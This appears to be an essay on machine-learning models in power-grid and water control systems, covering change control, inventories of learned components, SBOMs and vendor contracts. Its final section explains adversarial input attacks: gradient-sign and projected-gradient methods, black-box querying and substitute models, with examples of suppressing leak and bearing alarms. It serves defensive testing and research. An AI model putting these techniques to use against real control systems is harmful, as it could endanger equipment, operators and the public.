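# Adversarial robustness and change control for machine learning in critical infrastructure

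## How grids and plants are controlled, and where machine learning is used

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as transmitting electricity, treating drinking water or running a refinery. In recent years, the companies that own OT have begun to add machine learning models, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by engineers. These models forecast demand, spot failing equipment, sort alarms and, on some newer controllers, help control the physical process.

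These models create two problems for the people responsible for the equipment. First, someone who can slightly alter a model's inputs can sometimes make its output badly wrong. Adversarial robustness measures how far inputs can move, in stated ways, before the output becomes unacceptable. Second, retraining a model on newer data can change its behaviour even though nobody has changed a setting, a wire or a line of code. Change control, the procedure by which an organisation proposes, tests, approves, records and, if necessary, reverses a change, developed around settings, wires and code. How much either problem matters depends on where the model sits in the control system and how its output is used.

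### From sensor to actuator and back

Grid operators monitor the network through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). At a substation on a 230,000-volt line, for example, a transformer steps the voltage down to about a hundred volts, which instruments can handle. A remote terminal unit, a rugged computer on the site, converts this voltage into a number, and every few seconds the control centre's SCADA system collects it along with thousands of others. SCADA displays the readings on the operators' screens and passes them to the energy management system. This suite of programs works out the condition of the whole network from redundant, noisy measurements (state estimation), checks what would happen if a line failed, and helps to schedule generation.

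When the voltage sags, an operator can select a capacitor bank on the screen and confirm the choice. SCADA sends the command to the substation, where the terminal unit energises a coil that closes a circuit breaker. This connects the bank and raises the voltage. The breaker is the actuator, the device that physically carries out the command. The operator sees the result in the next round of readings.

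Much control happens locally, at the equipment itself. In a water works, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the level in a tank and runs its program many times a second, starting or stopping a pump as needed. The control room only sets the level to hold. On a power line, a protective relay opens a breaker when the current stays above a threshold for a set time, often within a tenth of a second and with no person involved.

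### Why OT is not office computing

In its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security, NIST, the US standards institute, attributes many of the differences between OT and office systems to the fact that logic running in OT acts directly on the physical world. A fault can injure people, damage the environment or wreck equipment that takes a long time to replace. Owners therefore rank the integrity and availability of their systems above the secrecy of their data, and safety above both. The incidents NIST lists include altered alarm thresholds and false readings that lead operators to take the wrong action.

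Relays and controllers can stay in service for decades, and owners cannot update them whenever a vendor publishes a fix. Taking a line or a transformer out of service requires an outage that planners book weeks or months ahead, and some process plants stop for maintenance only once in several years. NIST advises owners to install security patches quickly, but only after testing them under field conditions, on a test system if possible. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, published guidance on AI in OT with seven partner agencies. The agencies note that many sites rely on older equipment without the standard data formats or the computing power that models need. They also warn that a model may be too slow for the strict timing of a control process; a two-second delay that is acceptable in planning would make a model useless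 in a relay.

Unlike an office, a grid cannot wait for a failed server to be restored, so NIST asks for systems that degrade in steps, from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to manual operation with no automation.

### An ordinary change

These conditions explain why OT owners follow a formal process even for small changes, which can look excessive to outsiders. For example, if a new factory raises the normal load on a line, the utility may want to raise the relay's trip threshold from 600 to 720 amperes. A protection engineer writes a request with the old value, the new value and the reason, then simulates faults at various points to check that the relay nearest each fault still trips first and that neighbouring relays still provide backup. A second engineer reviews the study, and operations books an outage. During the outage, a technician loads the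 new settings file, injects test currents into the relay, and confirms that it does not trip at 700 amperes and does trip above 720 within the required time. The utility stores the file under a new revision number and keeps the old one so that a crew can restore it the same afternoon.

A firmware change, which replaces the relay's own program, follows the same procedure with different documents. The vendor supplies a version number and a checksum (a short code that shows whether a file has changed). The engineer then installs that version on a spare relay on a bench and repeats the tests before the utility updates the relays in the field. PLCs also have a physical safeguard, a key switch that NIST recommends keeping in the "Run" position except while someone is actively programming the device.

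This kind of change control assumes that comparing the files from before and after a change reveals every difference, and that an engineer can work out from those differences how the equipment will behave. Both assumptions hold when a setting changes from 600 to 720. When the change is to a model with a million fitted numbers, the comparison still reveals every difference, but an engineer can't work out from them how the equipment will behave.

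### Training, weights, test error and drift

Training fits a model to records. A model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand learns from records of past hours, each containing what the forecaster knew beforehand (the temperature, the hour, the demand a day earlier) and the demand that followed. A training program repeatedly runs the model on those inputs, compares its outputs with the actual demand and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. This is called supervised learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the operator that manages about 90% of the Texas load, also describes unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in records without right answers and is suited to detecting unusual readings, and reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error guided by a reward.

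Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The simplest demand forecaster has three of them:

demand = w₀ + w₁ × temperature + w₂ × demand yesterday

Training picks the values that minimize E, the average squared error over the records. A neural network chains many sums of this kind together, with a simple nonlinear step after each. The usual training method, back-propagation, calculates how E would change if each weight moved, and the program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error: w ← w − η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. According to *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), deep networks have millions and even billions of these free parameters. An engineer can read w₁ in the simple formula as megawatts per degree, but nobody can interpret a deep network's weights this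 way.

Test error is a model's error on records that the developers kept out of training. They need it because a model can fit its training records too closely, including their chance patterns, and then do badly on new data (overfitting). Test error is usually an average, so it can hide rare large errors. A forecaster that misses by 2% on 364 days and by 20% on the day of a winter storm has an average error of 2.05% for the year, although the storm is the day that matters to the grid. ERCOT's practice reflects this. It averages seven models to forecast battery charge and runs a further deep-learning model for some extreme weather conditions.

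Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the process or its data no longer resemble the training data. It can happen without any change to the model's weights, for example when households install solar panels, a data centre opens, a plant switches to a different raw material, or someone recalibrates a sensor. ERCOT expects to spend significant effort continuously tuning its models because the grid is evolving, at times very fast. Unlike a relay setting, which may stay correct for years, a model can become inaccurate if left alone. The usual remedy is retraining, which replaces the weights.

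### Where the models sit

CISA and ASD's ACSC classify uses of AI by the Purdue Model, an established way of describing a plant as a hierarchy of levels. The hierarchy fits a factory better than a grid operator, whose control centre spans several levels, but it shows how far a machine learning model is from the machinery.

Level 0 consists of the sensors and actuators. The agencies place no running model here, but these field devices supply the data. For grids, Chen and colleagues list SCADA readings, smart meters, phasor measurement units (instruments that take precisely timed readings many times a second) and simulation results as sources of training data.

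Level 1 holds the local controllers, such as PLCs and terminal units. According to the agencies, some modern ones run small pre-trained models to detect local anomalies, balance loads or keep the process in a known safe state. The agencies name no operator that does this, and ERCOT's account of its current uses includes nothing similar. The IEEE PSRC committee report *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection* lists neural-network detection of high-impedance faults as an emerging application. Such a fault, for example a fallen conductor on dry ground, draws too little current to trip an ordinary relay.

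Level 2 covers the supervision of a single process through SCADA and the operators' screens. Models at this level are used to detect early signs of equipment trouble in the incoming data, or to help with alarms, because a disturbance can produce more alarms than an operator can read. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) presents SEA-IT, a US national laboratory's alarm tool for SCADA that runs its model on the premises. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers a public demonstration of a similar assistant, aLLarMa. An operator types a question in plain English, such as which alarms are chattering (switching on and off repeatedly), and gets a table, a diagram and an explanation from a language model. The 2026 version adds basic suggested actions. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims this eliminates invented answers, but its presentation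 gives no test results to support the claim.

Level 3 covers a whole site. The agencies' standard example is predictive maintenance, in which a model uses past readings from a database called the historian to estimate when a machine will need repair. Among grid operators, ERCOT documents the clearest deployed case at about this distance from the equipment. One of its tools forecasts how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, individually and in total. Another forecasts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can cut their demand at short notice. Both tools update hourly and cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, the next day in hourly steps, and the next week.

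Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where the agencies expect most language models to be used, often on data exported from the lower levels. EPRI's Raphson, a planning assistant, belongs at these levels. An engineer states an objective, and the assistant drafts a scope of work for approval, runs batches of simulations and writes the report. In current trials it examines relays that misoperate in a protection study, and the tasks EPRI lists for its protection agent include checking coordination and updating settings. These are research experiments with simulation tools, but they mean that a model may soon draft the relay-setting request that an engineer writes today.

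### Advising, feeding, acting

The level describes how close a model is to the machinery. The harm an error can cause often depends more on what the model's output does, which the level doesn't describe.

Some models advise people, including the alarm assistants and ERCOT's two forecasts, which staff consult in a web tool for analysing market problems. The people advised can ignore the advice or check it against something else, so a bad recommendation affects a breaker only if someone acts on it.

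A model's output can also go straight into another program. A demand forecast may be shown to an operator as advice, or it may feed the software that schedules power stations, perhaps without anyone looking at it. Errors in such inputs can go unnoticed for a long time. ERCOT's dispatch program sets generators' output and produces real-time prices, and most of the pricing anomalies that ERCOT analysed came from erroneous input data. Some could remain undetected for over six months under the present rule-based checks, so ERCOT is developing a learned detector for them. Those inputs did not come from models, but a wrong forecast would enter the program in the same way.

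A model can also act directly, by changing a setpoint or opening a valve. The agencies urge caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop. They also say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

The agencies distinguish only between passive systems, whose recommendations can go through existing change management, and active systems, which directly influence control. A model that sends its output to another program is easy to overlook because it fits neither category well. No one reads that output as a recommendation, and the model does not operate equipment itself.

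### How widely utilities use them

Researchers were studying neural networks for load forecasting as early as 1990, as Chen and colleagues recount. Use in control rooms came much later and is still patchy. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a brochure from CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, draws on a survey of 109 participants from 26 countries, including 58 system operators, conducted in late 2022 and early 2023. From this and other evidence, the working group picked five applications based on their maturity and the sector's interest: renewable energy forecasting, dynamic security assessment (whether the grid would survive a sudden disturbance), alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, by the group's convenor, Marot (2024),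 draws on a survey of 110 experts and concludes that operators' research environments must change before they can develop such tools faster without lowering the standard of testing.

More recent accounts of how widely utilities use AI differ sharply. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025), from autumn 2025, summarises EPRI's view as good ideas with generally low maturity and adoption, although EPRI and its partners had by then collected 260 possible uses across the energy sector. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) puts 45% of utilities at broad deployment across several sites, another 17% at mature, scaled deployment, and only 15% at the exploring or piloting stage. Cisco's figures deserve less weight than EPRI's judgement because Cisco sells the networks that such projects need, and its question left each respondent to decide what counted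 as AI.

Some of the gap is probably real, though, and comes from asking about different work. T&D World reported that the consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives of 60 investor-owned US utilities in April 2026 and found companies moving past pilots into operational use. Asset inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management were furthest along, and planning was well behind. A utility can therefore use models to check photographs of all its poles without using any in its control room. In its *Market Insight*, the analyst firm Verdantix also describes adoption as accelerating in forecasting, asset intelligence and planning, while autonomous real-time control remains limited.

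ERCOT attributes the slow pace partly to the difficulty of explaining a model's output to power engineers. It also cites scattered and incomplete data, staff with little training in the methods, and security standards that restrict its use of cloud computing. EPRI Journal (2026) also raises the data problem and reports that most utilities are not yet ready to get the full value from AI.

Any of these counts may also be too low, because a utility can acquire a model without setting out to buy one. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that some OT devices now come with AI built in, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* describes an analysis of how vendors are incorporating it into SCADA and energy management systems. An executive answering a survey may not know about a classifier that came with a software upgrade. Utility Dive reports that New York's utility regulator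 has ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses.

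## What counts as a learned component, and how to keep an inventory

The weights file is too small a unit for an inventory of machine learning, because two installations with identical weights can behave quite differently. It is the obvious thing to list because staff can usually find it, copy it and check whether it has changed.

### Why the weights alone are not enough

Take a forecaster that predicts demand from temperature. Developers rarely feed a raw temperature into a model. They first subtract an average and divide by a typical spread, so that all the inputs have similar sizes. Suppose the average is 15 °C, the spread is 10 °C, and training has produced this formula:

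forecast = 3,000 MW + 240 MW × (temperature − 15) / 10

On a 35 °C afternoon, the forecast is 3,000 + 240 × (35 − 15) / 10 = 3,480 MW. The weights are 3,000 and 240, while the average temperature of 15 °C and the divisor of 10 are often stored in a separate scaling file. If an engineer recalculates the scaling from recent summers and the average becomes 25 °C while the divisor stays at 10, the same weights give 3,240 MW. A check of the weights file would not detect the change that lowered the forecast by 240 MW.

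Alarm thresholds have a similar effect. Suppose a vibration detector gives each pump a score between 0 and 1, and a pump with a worn bearing scores 0.72. The maintenance crew gets an alarm if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.8.

Each entry in the inventory is therefore a learned component, meaning a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data, together with the input processing and thresholds that shape its output. Sensors, data suppliers and the programs that use the output are not part of it. Without that limit, the component would include the whole control room, since almost anything upstream can alter a forecast. For example, if the weather supplier switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the formula would receive 95 instead of 35 and forecast 4,920 MW. That is a good reason to record the source and unit of the temperature, but not to count the supplier's computers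 as part of the component.

"AI" would be a poor heading for the inventory. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the term broadly enough to include ladder logic, the rules that engineers write by hand for a PLC. By that definition, a utility would list every controller it owns, while a manager who thinks of AI as chatbots might list almost nothing. Staff can more easily tell whether a component was fitted to data.

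### Hard cases

Suppose an engineer fitted a straight line to three summers of load and temperature records in 1998, and the utility still uses the coefficients in a spreadsheet. The fitted line is a learned component, though few people would call it AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their guidance mainly for machine learning and language models, but they say owners may also apply it to traditional statistical models. An engineer can read the coefficients, so testing the formula is quick. Its forecasts can still drift, because the records contain almost no rooftop solar.

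Every flow meter's calibration curve also fits the definition. However, the instrument shop already records those coefficients and rechecks them on a schedule, so a single inventory entry pointing to the calibration programme is enough.

A relay that contains a vendor's neural network for detecting high-impedance faults is harder to document because the utility may never see the weights. It still belongs in the inventory because whether the breaker opens depends on a model the vendor fitted to data. The utility can record the firmware version and checksum, and write "unknown" where the vendor won't describe the training data. A utility with 400 of these relays needs one record for the model and a list of the relays with the sensitivity setting on each. The setting counts as part of the component because two relays with the same firmware can behave differently if their settings differ.

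Some utilities may buy a cloud forecast as a data feed, receiving 24 numbers each morning without running a model themselves. The supplier can retrain its model overnight, and the changed forecasts will enter the utility's scheduling program the next morning in the same file format. I would therefore include such a feed in the inventory whenever a person or program at the utility acts on it directly. A weather forecast that only goes into the utility's own load forecaster can be listed as an input in that forecaster's record.

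Switching steps are the ordered list of breakers and disconnectors that staff open, close and earth before a crew works on a line. If a language-model assistant drafts them, an error that the reviewer misses could leave equipment live when the crew expects it to be dead. The component includes the model, its standing instructions from the utility or vendor, and its randomness setting. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same request can produce two different drafts. The station diagrams that the assistant consults are inputs, and the record should give their revision numbers, because an outdated diagram can make a draft wrong even when the model hasn't changed.

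A detector that only raises alarms belongs in the inventory, along with its threshold, because operators rely on it even when it raises no alarm. Once they trust it, they may stop checking the readings themselves, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that they can then miss safety information that the model misses. Too many false alarms also distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns.

### What a record should contain

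CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to inventory their AI components and the other components that rely on them. The second part is easy to skip because the people who build a model often don't know who uses its output. In *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article from the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, Keirsten Brager proposes recording which AI tools the utility has, where they run, what systems and data each one can reach, who uses it, and how its output affects those users' decisions.

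Those items describe the component's place in the organisation. To recognise a change or respond to a failure, engineers also need to know which version is running, what data it was trained on, how well it performed when last tested, and what takes over if they switch it off. The table shows a complete record for an invented day-ahead load forecaster.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of load forecasting, system operations; a named deputy covers absences |
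| Purpose | Forecast hourly demand for the next day, issued daily at 09:00 |
| Role | Feeds the scheduling program directly; operators also see it on a screen |
| Version and hash | Version 4.2; separate hashes for the weights, the scaling file and the code |
| Training data | Hourly demand and weather, January 2020 to September 2025; temperatures from −8 to 37 °C; 11 days with major outages removed; hash of the data file |
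| Input processing and limits | Scaling file 4.2; gaps of up to two hours filled with the last reading; forecasts outside 8,000–24,000 MW held for review |
| Inputs and sources | Metered demand from the historian; temperature forecasts in °C for six towns from a weather supplier; holiday calendar that staff update by hand |
| Consumers of the output | Scheduling program; reserve calculation; a spreadsheet at the fuel-purchasing desk |
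| Fallback | Demand on the same weekday last week, corrected for temperature; the shift supervisor makes the switch |
| Vendor connections | Weather feed, inbound only; no vendor access to the forecaster; the weather supplier may change its own model without notice |
| Last validation | April 2026, on records from October 2025 to March 2026; average error 2.1%, worst hour 11.4% |

A hash, like the checksum on relay firmware, almost certainly changes if even one digit of the file changes. A version number is less reliable because someone has to remember to update it. The three hashes in the example matter because an engineer can change the scaling without changing the weights, as in the temperature example.

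The range of training temperatures is useful on a 41 °C day, which is hotter than any in the forecaster's training data. People usually discover entries like the fuel desk's spreadsheet only by asking around. If the utility withdraws the forecaster on a Friday, the scheduling program will switch to the fallback, but the spreadsheet may keep using Thursday's figures until someone notices.

Keeping eleven fields up to date for every component takes time, and a small water utility may not manage it. I think such a utility should start with owner, role, consumers and fallback. Staff can fill these in without the vendor's help, and an operator needs them when a model goes wrong at night.

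### CIP-002 and the 15-minute test

Large North American utilities already keep a mandatory inventory of computer systems. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. Under CIP-002, a utility identifies the systems that matter to the grid and rates them as high, medium or low impact. The rating determines which security requirements apply. FERC (2026) approved the latest version, CIP-002-8, in March, but it will take effect later.

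The inventory starts with a time test. NERC's definition of a bulk electric system (BES) Cyber Asset, quoted in the Federal Register (2013), includes a device only if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes of its required operation, misoperation or failure to operate. A relay clearly meets this test, and so does a SCADA server from which someone could open breakers.

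Now suppose the load forecaster in the table makes a bad forecast at 09:00 on Monday. It predicts 18,500 MW for 18:00 on Tuesday, when demand will reach 20,000 MW. Fifteen minutes later the grid is still running normally. The scheduling program then leaves two large steam units off because the forecast shows no need for them. By Tuesday afternoon operators can see that demand is far above the forecast, but the steam units take twelve hours to start and can't be ready for the evening peak. The operators call on reserves, fast-starting gas turbines and imports from neighbours, which is enough on most days. If another large plant has failed, or the neighbours are short of power in the same heatwave, they may have to disconnect customers. The harm comes 33 hours after the error, so a server that runs only this forecaster can fall outside the test.

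The 15-minute limit is a reasonable way to decide which devices need strict security, but it works badly for deciding which models a utility should know about. It concentrates expensive protection on equipment whose failure leaves no time for correction. A day-ahead forecast usually gets several corrections before it matters, because utilities issue new forecasts during the day, and they hold reserves for ordinary errors. Ampyx Cyber similarly says that a tool outside the CIP standards can still carry operational risk, and that it has to be in the utility's inventory before anyone can assign an owner.

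The result also depends on where the utility installs the forecaster. A copy on an energy management system server, which is already in scope for other reasons, will be behind the CIP protections, but an identical copy on an office server might not be. Even inside the scope, the impact rating doesn't measure a model's influence. FERC describes a revised criterion that gives a control centre points for each transmission line it monitors and controls, with more points for higher voltages. A threshold of 6,000 points separates medium from low impact, subject to some exclusions. An alarm sorter and a program that operates breakers could get the same rating because they serve the same lines.

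Until recently the standards were also built around physical devices. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that a FERC order will require utilities to identify and track virtual machines too, once the revised standards become enforceable in several years. A forecasting model that runs on its own virtual machine will then be a little easier to find, but the inventory entry will still describe the machine, not the model. The configuration baseline that CIP-010 requires has a related weakness with retrained models.

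### The OT asset list

Utilities outside the scope of the CIP standards can use CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), a voluntary guide that CISA wrote with eight partner agencies. It tells owners to combine a physical inspection with a network survey, record each asset's attributes, and group the assets by function or criticality.

Its recommended fields are suited to finding and defending equipment. The fourteen high-priority fields include manufacturer, model (the manufacturer's model number), location, network address, communication protocols and user accounts. The responsible department and the firmware version are only medium priority. There is no field for weights, training data or the users of an output. An engineer could record some of this in the free-text description, but that field is low priority.

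The guide leaves room for learned components because each organisation decides what counts as an asset. It also recommends documenting process dependencies, which could include the path from a forecaster to a scheduling program. But its rule for keeping the list current is to update it whenever someone adds or removes a device, even in an emergency. Retraining the forecaster doesn't add or remove a device, so a utility could follow the rule and still have an outdated list.

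I think extending this list makes more sense than starting a separate one. The forecaster's record can include the server's asset number, and the server's entry can include the forecaster's record number. Then a technician who plans to replace the server will see that tomorrow's generation schedule depends on it.

### Bills of materials for models

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, including the components inside those components. SBOMs are used mainly for security. When researchers find a flaw in a common library, a utility can search its SBOMs to see which products contain that library. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes CISA's position from 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data.

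The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can already hold much of this information, but the vendor still has to supply it. CycloneDX has a component type for machine learning models, and a developer's proposal on GitHub, *Minimum Elements*, puts training techniques in an attached model card and lists datasets as separate components. SPDX has had an AI profile since version 3.0, with fields for data preprocessing, known limitations, the decision thresholds behind reported metrics and the degree of autonomy.

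In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what an SBOM for AI should contain at minimum. It includes hashes of the model and of the datasets, the model's ancestry, its input preprocessing, the origin of the training data, and the flow of data between components. It also includes statistical properties of each dataset, such as the mean and range. The list is voluntary and supplements the ordinary SBOM. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, written for water utilities, emphasises that such a list can reveal which external services an AI system depends on.

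The G7 list covers where the model came from better than the load forecaster's record does, but it covers what happens to the model's output less well. A vendor can supply the hash and describe the training data, but it can't know that the fuel desk copies the forecast into a spreadsheet, or who switches to last week's demand when the forecaster fails. The list's example performance measures, such as uptime and response time, also wouldn't reveal an average forecast error of 2.1%.

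The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered adding a field for how much decision-making or autonomy a system has. Its members agreed that the field could help assess the damage from a compromise, but they left it out, partly because countries may handle this through other rules, including safety requirements. This is a serious omission for OT, since a model that advises an operator and a model that moves a valve could have nearly identical bills of materials. The utility therefore has to add each model's role to its inventory.

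In July 2026, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* added component hashes to the expected fields for general SBOMs and strengthened the rule that SBOM authors should mark unknown information explicitly. A utility that sees "unknown" beside a component knows to ask the vendor about it, but might overlook a blank field. The document does not cover the extra fields that AI systems may need.

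### Finding what vendors haven't declared

Staff can only fill in records for components they know about. Ampyx Cyber describes two ways a learned component can arrive without a project. Software that has been in service for years can gain an AI function when its vendor switches one on, and staff can give a tool they already use access to more data. Either can happen without anyone filing a change request.

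Network monitoring finds some of these components. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* reports that US agencies recommend building OT inventories through passive monitoring, which records traffic without sending anything to delicate equipment. A controller that starts contacting a vendor's cloud service after an upgrade is worth investigating. A model that runs entirely inside a relay creates no such traffic, so the absence of new connections is only weak evidence that a device has no learned component.

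An SBOM can help find models that monitoring misses. Vendors often run trained models with standard libraries, such as ONNX Runtime or TensorFlow Lite. If one of these appears in the SBOM of an alarm package that supposedly has no AI features, someone should ask the vendor what it is for. Searching for these libraries will miss models that a vendor runs with its own code.

I would also have staff trace each number that enters the scheduling program, and each recommendation on the operators' screens, back to a measurement, a hand-written rule or something fitted to data. This is slow, but it finds old spreadsheets and purchased forecasts, which a network scan or an SBOM would probably miss. The utility needs to repeat at least part of the exercise after major upgrades, which may make the inventory out of date.

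### Contract terms

For models inside vendors' products, the utility mostly depends on what the vendor will tell it. The utility has the most bargaining power before it signs the purchase contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that owners negotiate for explicit details of AI features, an SBOM, and information about the models' supply chain, including where the vendor hosts them. They also want vendors to notify customers of any signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Ordinary vulnerability notices may not cover this, since a model can give dangerous advice without having a security flaw.

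A disclosure clause that covers "AI features" lets the vendor decide what counts as AI, and the vendor could in good faith omit a fault classifier it has sold for ten years. A clause that covers any function whose behaviour the vendor fitted to data is harder to misread. It should require disclosure at purchase and again before any upgrade that adds, replaces or retrains such a function, with enough notice for the utility to update its record and decide what to test.

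CISA and ASD's ACSC also suggest terms that give the owner some control after disclosure. These specify when the operator can switch AI features on or off, whether the product can work without a continuous connection to the vendor, and whether the vendor may train models on the utility's operational data. Being able to switch off an unwanted feature is especially valuable in equipment that has to stay in service, because the utility's only other remedy may be to replace the device.

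Utilities under the CIP standards also need the vendor's cooperation during audits. Morgan Lewis warns that, with virtualised systems, a utility may need the vendor to supply documents overnight and have experts available to explain its controls. The utility remains responsible for demonstrating compliance even when a third party does the work, so a vendor's undocumented promise is of little use.

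Large utilities can insist on such terms, but a small water district buying one controller probably can't. It may have to rely on joint purchasing or on documents the law requires manufacturers to prepare. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. That should make the SBOM easier to request, though the Act doesn't require manufacturers to publish it.

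## What an adversarial input change is

An adversarial input change is a small alteration to a model's inputs, designed to make the output wrong. For example, a water company might use a learned leak detector that turns readings from its tanks and pipes into a score and raises an alarm when the score is high. An attacker who can adjust some of those readings during a leak would look for the adjustment that lowers the score most without being noticed.

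### The definition

Let x be the true readings, y the correct answer, f the model and d the change. The loss L measures how far the output is from the correct answer, as the squared error does in training. The attacker's problem is to

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over every d in S

where S, the allowed set, contains the changes that this attacker could make. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem in this form. Whereas training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, the attacker raises it by adjusting the inputs.

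A model is robust over a set S of input changes if its output stays acceptable for every change in S. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it specifies S. For example, a leak detector may withstand any 1 mm change in the reported levels but fail when they change by 5 mm.

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, instead look for the smallest d that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. A tester can use this version to find out how close a model is to failing, and the other version to find out how badly it can fail within fixed limits.

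Attacks on forecasting models need a small adjustment because the true values don't exist yet when the attack takes place. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, study attacks on electricity price forecasts. They use the model's own unaltered forecast as a stand-in for the true prices and add a little random noise to it. Without the noise, the error and its gradient would both start at zero, so the search would have no direction to follow.

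Their attacks are either untargeted, pushing the forecast away from the truth in any direction, or targeted, pushing it towards values the attacker has picked. Their target was the day's price curve, turned upside down around its average and stretched threefold. Such a forecast could lead a factory to schedule its production for the expensive hours.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each standardised so that one unit is its usual spread. Some weights are 0.05 and the rest are −0.05. An attacker moves every input by 0.02. For a temperature with a usual spread of 10 °C, that is a change of 0.2 °C.

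Each input then shifts the score by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. If the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, all the shifts point the same way and the total is

100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1

If the same small moves have independent random signs, they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero and the standard deviation is √100 × 0.001 = 0.01. The aligned change is ten times that standard deviation. Random signs have a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of producing it, or about one in 10³⁰, so a tester who only adds random noise will almost certainly never find it.

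The pump with the worn bearing, described in the previous section, scored 0.72 against an alarm threshold of 0.7. If its score came from a sum like this one, random changes would lower it below the threshold less than 3% of the time. The aligned change could lower it to 0.62, and the crew would get no alarm.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula. If a model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input changes by ε, the aligned shift is εmn. When the weights are equal in size, the aligned shift is √n times the standard deviation of the random shift, so models with many inputs are more exposed. An attacker who can change only ten of the 100 inputs gets a shift of 0.01, which is no larger than the ordinary effect of noise on all 100.

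### Gradients and non-linear models

In a weighted sum, the sign of each weight shows the attacker which way to move the corresponding input. A neural network has no single weight for each input, but the attacker can get the same information by running back-propagation with the weights fixed, which gives the effect of each input on the loss. One pass covers all the inputs and takes about as much computation as running the model a few times, whereas trying every combination of signs for 100 inputs would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs.

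The simplest attack takes a single step, d = ε × sign(∂L/∂x). Goodfellow and colleagues call it the fast gradient sign method.

In a non-linear model, the gradient changes with the inputs. The inflow reading may hardly affect the score while a tank is half full but affect it strongly once the tank is nearly full. A single large step can therefore fail to change the score as intended, and a change that works at noon may fail at midnight. Most attackers in the research literature use projected gradient descent, in which they take several small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and move the change back into S whenever it leaves. Kortmann and Cramer take ten steps.

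The search can also get stuck on a local peak, where every small step lowers the loss although a higher peak exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found many separate peaks of similar height. A modest number of restarts may therefore come close to the worst case. But an isolated higher peak could still exist, and the experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs rather than plant data.

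Non-linearity can also help the defender. A network can in principle give an almost constant output around normal readings and still respond sharply elsewhere, which a weighted sum can't do. Researchers disagree about why ordinary training doesn't produce such networks. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes three explanations: pockets of rare inputs that training never covers, nearly linear behaviour, and reliance on predictive features that small changes can spoil. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, the one-step method made a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. The method's success supports the second explanation, since a single straight step should rarely work on a highly curved function.

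### Attacks without access to the weights

An attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its output can still estimate the gradient. They change one input slightly at a time and record how the output changes, which takes 101 queries for 100 inputs. If the output is only "alarm" or "no alarm", they have to search along the boundary between the two. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

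An attacker can send 1,000 queries quickly to a cloud service that answers in milliseconds. The same number would take about six weeks against a forecaster that runs once an hour, and each query puts altered data into a working control system, where someone may notice it. The attacker must also be able to see the forecast.

The attacker can instead train a substitute model on similar data, calculate the gradients there, and use the resulting change against the real model. This often works because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to draw similar boundaries. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the realistic case for grids and plants, because utilities keep their models in well-protected control centres, but the data needed for a substitute, such as temperature records for load forecasting, is often public. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes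 an attack harder but does not rule it out.

### Noise, faults, drift, poisoning and falsified data

Several other things can also make a model's output wrong, and they need different remedies.

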